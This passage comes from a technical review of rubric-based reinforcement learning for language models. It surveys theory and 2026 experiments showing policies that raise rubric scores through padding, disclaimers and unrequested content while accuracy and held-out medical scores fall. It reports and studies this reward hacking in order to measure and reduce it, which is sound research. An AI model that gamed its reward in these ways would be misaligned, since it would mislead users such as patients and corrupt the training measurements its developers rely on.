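A response can get worse overall even as its number of flaws falls, if the new flaws are severe enough. Suppose all 10 flaws in the original example are minor, with a weight of 1. Training cuts the caught flaws from 8 to 2 but adds two uncaught major flaws, each with a weight of 5. The number of flaws falls from 10 to 6, but total severity rises from 10 to 14.

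The assumption of equal severity looks particularly weak in medicine. The errors rubrics most often missed included wrong doses and thresholds, which Farrow's reviewers always considered serious. Weighting the coverage rate by severity fixes this for flaws in the sample, but can't account for serious flaws that appear only later.

#### When a rubric can rank policies the wrong way round

A few omissions are harmless if they matter little enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how little that is. They call a proxy reward *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

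$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, because the smallest difference between its scores is 1 point, and the missing point for the kitchen can at most cancel that difference.

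The ear-infection rubric fails this test badly. Its weights are 6, 5, 7, 2 and −8, so two answers can differ by as little as 1 point. If the weights are right and every quality can vary separately, the rubric passes only if everything it omits is worth no more than 1 point in total, compared with 28 points for what it lists. The list would then have to contain about 97% of what matters, but aspirin alone is worth 10 points.

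The condition is even stricter for language models, because they choose their responses partly at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives the first robot 1 point and the second 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9. That proxy was safe for fixed plans, but it is hackable here because it ranks the worse robot higher.

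Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the set of policies includes every small change to some policy's action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies are considered.

For a finite list of policies, such as a few saved versions of a model, there is usually some simpler proxy that never reverses the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem behind this result by adding a condition that rules out, among other cases, a list of only two policies. With two, a proxy that scores them differently must either match the true ranking or reverse it. Choosing among a few versions of a model with an incomplete rubric can therefore be safe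 even when training on that rubric isn't, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular rubric will work.

Under the stricter result, a rubric with 99% coverage counts as hackable, just as one with 50% does. The result requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, regardless of whether training would ever reach them or how much quality would be lost. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem is a good reason not to treat any coverage rate as proof of safety, but it doesn't help choose between two imperfect rubrics.

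### Measuring again as the policy changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when an incomplete objective can work. Suppose the objective lists the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and the agent takes resources from omitted attributes only when it can spend them on listed ones. Then, near the starting point, raising the objective also raises utility. As the agent uses up the omitted attributes, they become more valuable, and the list eventually goes out of date. If the designer revises it often enough for the agent's rate of change, utility keeps rising until the most valuable omitted attribute matters as much as the listed ones.

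For a rubric, this suggests writing criteria for the worst current problems, training for a while, and then checking which problems are now the worst. The theorem doesn't specify how long to train before checking, because that depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. A single early check can mislead. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger judge's score for one model peaked around step 240 and then declined while the training judge's score kept rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also documents declines after training.

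At each check, experts should read base and trained responses to the same prompts, shuffled together and unlabeled, and list the flaws in both. The useful figures are the number and severity of flaws per response that the rubric catches and misses. The coverage rate alone can't distinguish good training from bad, since it falls either way in the ten-flaw example. If the researchers then add criteria for the flaws they found, they need new prompts for the next measurement, or the repaired rubric will look better than it is.

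Some of this can be done before training starts, using responses like those Tkachenko and colleagues generate to meet every criterion. If such a response does meet every criterion, the rubric catches none of its remaining flaws, so its coverage rate is zero however good the response is. Here too, the number and severity of the flaws are more informative than the rate.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, argue that refining a rubric on available responses misses those that exploit the rubric. They deliberately attacked their rubrics and repaired them, and the repaired rubrics gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons. Checks during training are still necessary, because a model told to find a loophole may miss the one that another model learns to exploit during training.

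### Drawing new criteria from responses during training

The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds to the rubric throughout training. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of prompts with human-written rubrics, one general and one scientific. At each step, the method does the following for every prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step.
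2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs and lists differences that the existing criteria don't cover.
3. It turns the important differences into weighted criteria. Each must come from something in one of the two responses, not from o3-mini's own knowledge.
4. After removing duplicates, the method adds the new criteria, about eight in all, to the human-written rubric.
5. A grader scores the policy's responses on the combined rubric, and GRPO updates the policy.

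One new criterion was that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". A criterion like that could stop a policy from earning points by padding its answers.

#### A bound on the effect of unlisted criteria

The paper includes a formal bound on how much missing criteria can distort a single training step. It assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and that the rubric contains some of them, with the right weights and a perfect grader. Let $g_U$ be the update direction (the gradient) under the full list and $g_R$ the direction under the rubric. Then

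$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The last factor is the total size of the weights of all unlisted criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding an unlisted criterion to the rubric with the right weight reduces the last factor and therefore the bound.

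The bound depends on total missing weight, which a coverage rate doesn't measure. A coverage rate reflects only flaws that occurred in the sample, but the missing weight also includes criteria that no sampled response violated. The bound also covers just one step, and small errors in the same direction can add up over hundreds of steps.

The proof shows that an unlisted criterion affects the ideal update only if responses to the same prompt differ on it. If the policy never recommends aspirin, the missing aspirin criterion makes no difference to that step. Once a few responses recommend it, training on the full list would push the policy away from them, but training on the rubric would not. A gap in the rubric that is harmless early in training can therefore become harmful later.

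#### Results

The table shows win rates in percent. The last column comes from models trained on the scientific prompts, and the others come from models trained on the general prompts.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Scientific prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 31.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
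| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs with the initial model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 61.0 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

Training on criteria from pairs of responses mostly worked better than training on the alternatives. On AlpacaEval, the better variant beat the human-written rubric by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after adjusting for length. Training on the human-written rubric raised the unadjusted win rate by 16.4 points but left the adjusted rate almost unchanged, so much of the apparent improvement may come from longer answers.

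These results show that the new criteria were useful, but not how complete the rubrics became, because the researchers didn't count the flaws the rubrics missed before and after training. The method also can't detect a flaw that both responses in a pair share. If both recommend aspirin, there is no difference to turn into a criterion. Comparing with the initial model should help when a flaw has spread during training, since the initial model's response may not have it. Comparing with the previous step probably wouldn't help, because the two policies are almost the same.

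#### Dropping old criteria and timing the updates

Other methods also remove criteria. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research assistant with rubrics, adding criteria during training to reward new strengths and penalize new bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score. To limit computation, the system drops any added criterion on which all current responses score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most across responses. It keeps the initial criteria for each prompt throughout training.

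Keeping some criteria permanently is sensible because, as *RubricCraft* notes, a safety requirement may still be necessary even when every response meets it. If the system dropped a criterion against recommending aspirin because no response currently did so, later responses could recommend it without losing points. A coverage rate measured during training should therefore use the criteria active at that moment.

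Methods also differ in when they update the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the policy and adapts the criteria at every training step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to improving the rubric when rewards stay saturated and no longer separate responses well. Saturation is a good sign that the policy has stopped learning from the rubric, but harm can begin well before that. As the count goes from 10 flaws to 13, the rubric score may still be rising and separating responses while the uncaught flaws increase.

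## What happened when models were trained on incomplete rubrics

In 2026, four research groups trained models on rubrics, mainly RubricHub's model-written ones, and then judged the results by some other standard. All four found that responses got worse in some way while the rubric score was still rising, but they disagree about how much of the decline comes from missing criteria.

### Separating grading mistakes from gaps in the rubric

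In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used a panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to separate grading mistakes from gaps in the rubric. The panel regraded the policy's responses on the same criteria to find grading mistakes. It also compared the trained model's responses with the base model's, once with the rubric and once without it, to find gaps.

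The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or science prompts, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The strong grader matched the panel's majority verdict on about 92% of criteria. The weak grader matched it on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria.

The weak grader's mistakes accounted for more of the policy's apparent gains as training went on. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly met according to the training grader and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell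 to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain.

Even with the strong grader, the rubric favored responses that the panel otherwise thought were worse. In the medical run, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubric, the panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

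| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The strongly graded science model came closer to its base model but still won just 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

The judges scored these responses without a rubric, but their instructions listed the dimensions in the table and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with those instructions will tend to mark down long answers, and the trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the base model's. The panel's members agreed fairly well with human experts on whether a response met a single criterion, but the study has no human preferences to compare with the overall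 verdicts.

The conflict was milder on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 57% when judging without it.

#### Criteria that reward content

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics say too much about what to include and too little about what to avoid. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of facts, disclaimers or formatting carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. (In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.)

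Training raised the share of criteria rewarding content that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share they met of criteria penalizing faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, even though the panel rated the trained model's answers slightly less safe.

Longer answers probably explain much of the loss of accuracy. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the content-rewarding criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). This resembles the earlier example, in which a longer answer has more uncaught flaws even though its error rate stays the same.

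This evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't train on a rubric with more penalties to see whether the errors went away, and they ran each configuration only once. The weights also don't prove that criteria were missing. Part of the 8.6% belongs to catch-all criteria such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", and in rubrics that include one, the problem may instead be a low weight or a grader that can't spot the errors.

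The study also includes a warning sign for reward hacking that takes little compute. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble the ones it writes when it can see the rubric. This measure closely tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Because it tracks the rubric score, it can't detect a decline in qualities the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the measure kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the base model when it judged without the rubric.

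### Testing on held-out criteria

When a grader judges responses without a rubric, the cause of its verdict can be hard to trace. Researchers can instead hold back a separate set of criteria and score both the base and trained models on it. If the trained model scores higher than the base model on the ordinary criteria but lower on the held-out ones, and the same grader scored both sets, the difference must come from the content of the criteria.

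*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used this test on Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical rubrics. One measure was the usual HealthBench score, which is based on the criteria written for each conversation and which the paper calls "rubric coverage". The other used HealthBench's consensus criteria, a separate set that physicians wrote to check things such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

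The usual score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, averaged over three training runs, while the held-out score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Much of the drop came early. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model on 300 prompts, the held-out score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's 10,890-character reply failed both held-out criteria that applied. According to one of them, a wordy emergency referral could distract the user from seeking care.

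The direction of this result is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers for the main figures. The held-out score fell from 78.0 to 69.8 under a grader from the same family as the training grader, and from 33.7 to 14.4 under GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did (a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), but it was furthest behind on criteria about complex responses, which is a concern because one model's answers are about four times as long as the other's.

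Like any second rubric, held-out criteria can share the first one's omissions.

#### Optimization pressure

Training with a strong penalty for moving away from the base model brought the held-out score back to 49.3, but the usual score then rose only to 28.4, a gain one third as large as before. The penalty seems to have prevented harm mostly by limiting how much the model learned.

Training the model to imitate RubricHub's example responses worked much better. The resulting model scored 66.3 on the held-out criteria, above the base model. Each example was the best of six by rubric score, and choosing the best of six optimizes for that score much less strongly than hundreds of steps of GRPO. But the examples came with the dataset, not from the policy, so their quality may explain the improvement.

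### Editing answers before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes a test that needs no training. The researchers edited the base model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how each edit changed the training reward, on a 100-point scale:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
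| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting an answer's key recommendation or adding a risky test changed the reward about as little as paraphrasing the answer did. An answer that lost its most important advice but named one extra item could score about 6 points higher than before.

The last two rows work like the planted-error tests described earlier. Unlike those tests, the first two rows show which changes training will encourage. Anyone about to train on a rubric could test both kinds of edit beforehand.

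The test doesn't always predict harm, though. Adding unrequested material also raised scores considerably in creative and professional writing (+18.9), yet training on those tasks improved the answers by every measure in the paper. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that models trained on writing may work the extra material into the text instead of appending it.

### When judges preferred the trained model

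The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, and had two judges compare them with the base model without seeing a rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the *base* model:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

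Training on a weighted sum of criteria doesn't always make answers worse. Both judges preferred the trained model by a wide margin on writing tasks and by a smaller margin on dialogue.

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but more repetitive. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged redundancy separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% for the base model. It apparently gave more weight to completeness than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. A researcher surveying a field might prefer the more complete answers, while a student with a quick question might prefer the less repetitive ones, so it isn't clear that this model got worse.

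### Missing criteria or the weighted sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the harm to rubrics that don't specify important failures, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the main decision by meeting several easy criteria.

To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria combine. They sorted each rubric into two to five groups, and an answer earned a group's weight only if it satisfied every criterion in the group:

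$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is the sum of their weights (ignoring minus signs), and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not.

Suppose the ear-infection rubric groups pain medicine with warning signs, for a weight of 13, and groups the other three criteria, for a weight of 15. An answer that lacks only the warning signs now scores 15/28, or 0.54, because it gets no credit for pain medicine unless it also includes the warning signs. If each criterion counted separately with the same weights, the answer would score 21/28, or 0.75. The answer that recommends aspirin still scores 1, because regrouping the five criteria doesn't add one about aspirin.

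In the paper's full method, ProRubric, a model also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a *failure clause*, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers also tried having the grader read the original criteria and give one overall rating, as Gunjal and colleagues did. In another test, they added a single criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user.

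| Training reward | Held-out score | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | – |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 0% |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 32% |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 38% |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 30% |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 38% |
| Weighted sum plus the new criterion | 34.2 | 29% |
| ProRubric plus the new criterion | 43.1 | 61% |

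#### Evidence for the weighted sum

The grouped version is the best evidence that aggregation matters. It added no new content, yet it recovered about a third of the loss, and its worst training run beat the best run that used the weighted sum. Missing criteria therefore can't explain all of the loss.

Other changes that kept the weighted sum had little effect on the held-out score. Halving the response length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria left the score at 25.3.

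The overall rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grader seems to have penalized flaws that no criterion mentions. In the answer-editing test, recommending an unnecessary test lowered the score by 4.5 points under the overall rating, compared with 1.4 under grouping. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the grader filling gaps in the rubric.

#### Evidence for missing criteria

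The abstract of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* states that "the medical criteria are not to blame". That seems too strong, because adding one criterion recovered 8.2 points of the loss, almost as much as the 10.8 points recovered by ProRubric's grouping. Using both recovered 17.1 points, close to the sum of their separate effects, so they probably fix mostly different problems.

The new criterion has a built-in advantage because, as the researchers point out, it requires nearly the same thing as the held-out criteria. They therefore don't count it as part of their method. The training grader also applied it badly. It marked 54% of the base model's answers as failing, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged about half of a sample of those verdicts unwarranted.

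Failure clauses also add content, so their effect counts as evidence for missing criteria. They raised the held-out score by 2.3 points, which is within the usual variation between ProRubric's training runs. Their effect is clearer in the answer-editing experiment, where the unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric.

In science, the content of the rubric seems to matter more. Training on the weighted sum lowered a separate measure of appropriateness by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, while grouping the original criteria, using one overall rating, and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2.

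Both explanations seem partly right, and about 40% of the medical loss remains after both remedies. The result for grouping complicates predicting training outcomes from a coverage rate, because the grouped rubric contains the same criteria and so catches the same flaws, but training on it did less damage. In terms of the break-even condition, grouping seems to slow the growth of uncaught flaws without changing how many the rubric catches at the start.

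### Criteria that lose out to other criteria

Sometimes a quality declines during training even though the rubric asks for it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's chat, science and medical rubrics and tracked parts of the score separately. For chat, they had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety.

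The total score kept rising, but the score on the rubrics' conciseness criteria fell steadily, because the policy could gain more points on other criteria by listing extra content than it lost on conciseness. A coverage rate would still count excess length as a caught flaw in every rubric with a conciseness criterion.

The researchers then changed GRPO to compare responses within each dimension, rather than by total score, and to give the dimensions equal influence. Late in training, the average win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, rose from 67.4% to 72.5%, although the total rubric score was about the same. Responses with the same total score can evidently differ in quality, depending on which criteria they meet.

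#### What a preference model adds

Xia and colleagues also think the rubrics miss whole dimensions of quality, because each prompt's rubric covers only two to five. This is weak evidence by itself, since a request for a birthday poem may not need a safety criterion.

Their better evidence comes from a reward model that predicts which response people would prefer overall. They removed the part of its score that the rubric could explain:

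$$u = \frac{p - \sum_d \beta_d a_d}{\tau}$$

$p$ is the response's preference score and $a_d$ is its score on rubric dimension $d$, both relative to the other responses in its group. The fitted weights $\beta_d$ give the best linear prediction of $p$ from the rubric scores, and $\tau$ puts the remainder on a standard scale. If the rubric covered everything that affects the preference model's score, $u$ should be mostly noise.

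Training on the remainder together with the rubric dimensions gave the best results:

| Training reward | Average Arena-Hard win rate, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.4% |
| Preference model only | 77.1% |
| Rubric plus the full preference score | 78.1% |
| Rubric dimensions plus the remainder | 79.6% |

The preference model evidently responds to something useful that the rubric score lacks. It could be a missing criterion, but the remainder also reflects grading mistakes and effects that a linear prediction can't capture. Arena-Hard relies on a model's overall preferences, so the reward model and the benchmark may simply favor some of the same qualities. The researchers tested this method only on chat because science and medicine lacked ready-made preference models.

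### Rubric Dropout and the grader

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues measured reward hacking by having the training grader and a stronger judge score the same responses on the same criteria. For an 8B model on the hard part of HealthBench, the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points during training. Because the grader and the judge used the same criteria, the gap mainly reflects grading mistakes and is weak evidence of what the rubric leaves out.

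The decline in the stronger judge's score is harder to interpret. Missing criteria could have contributed, because the physicians' criteria used in the test don't appear in the training rubrics. But grading mistakes probably explain most of this decline too. The training grader was GPT-4o-mini, and in Mahmoud's medical runs, the HealthBench score fell back noticeably with that grader and hardly at all with a stronger one.

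The proposed remedy is to ignore a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Ignoring 30% to 50% raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The policy still eventually trains on all the criteria, because a different set is ignored each time, so these gains don't show that completeness is unimportant.

With 60% dropout, the medical score ended half a point lower than without dropout. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. That is plausible, but a half-point difference between two single runs is hardly evidence for it.

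### No study measured coverage first

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that incomplete rubrics can lead to reward hacking through the qualities they don't measure. No published study seems to have tested this directly by measuring how much several rubrics leave out, training a model on each, and checking whether the least complete ones do the most harm. The four research groups didn't have experts list the base model's flaws and match them to criteria, so their rubrics' coverage rates are unknown.

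Some studies measure a rubric's quality by something other than coverage and then train a model on it. Tkachenko and colleagues first checked how well Rubricon's scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained on Rubricon's rubrics then did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method. RubricArmor's more accurate rubrics also produced better models in most comparisons. But better weights or clearer wording can improve a rubric's accuracy or its agreement with expert rubrics without helping it catch more flaws.

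Counting what a rubric contains is also a poor substitute. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the number of dimensions and constraints in rubrics from several sources. It concludes that repeated rounds of rubric generation trade coverage against specificity and other strengths rather than steadily improving quality.

*RARE* (2026) has the most useful design. The researchers trained a model to write video scripts, revised the rubric partway through, and then continued training from the same checkpoint in two branches, one with the old rubric and one with the revised one. Both branches used the same data in the same order. At all three checkpoints where they tried this, the revised rubric led to better scripts. This is good evidence that the content of a rubric affects what a model learns, but it doesn't show how much more complete the revised rubric was.

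The same design could test coverage directly. Researchers could delete different shares of a rubric's criteria, measure the uncaught share for each version on the same responses, and train one branch on each version. Experts would then compare the branches' responses without knowing which branch wrote them. The four main studies trained models with only 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on criteria that other models wrote, so ideally this test would use a much larger policy and expert-written rubrics.
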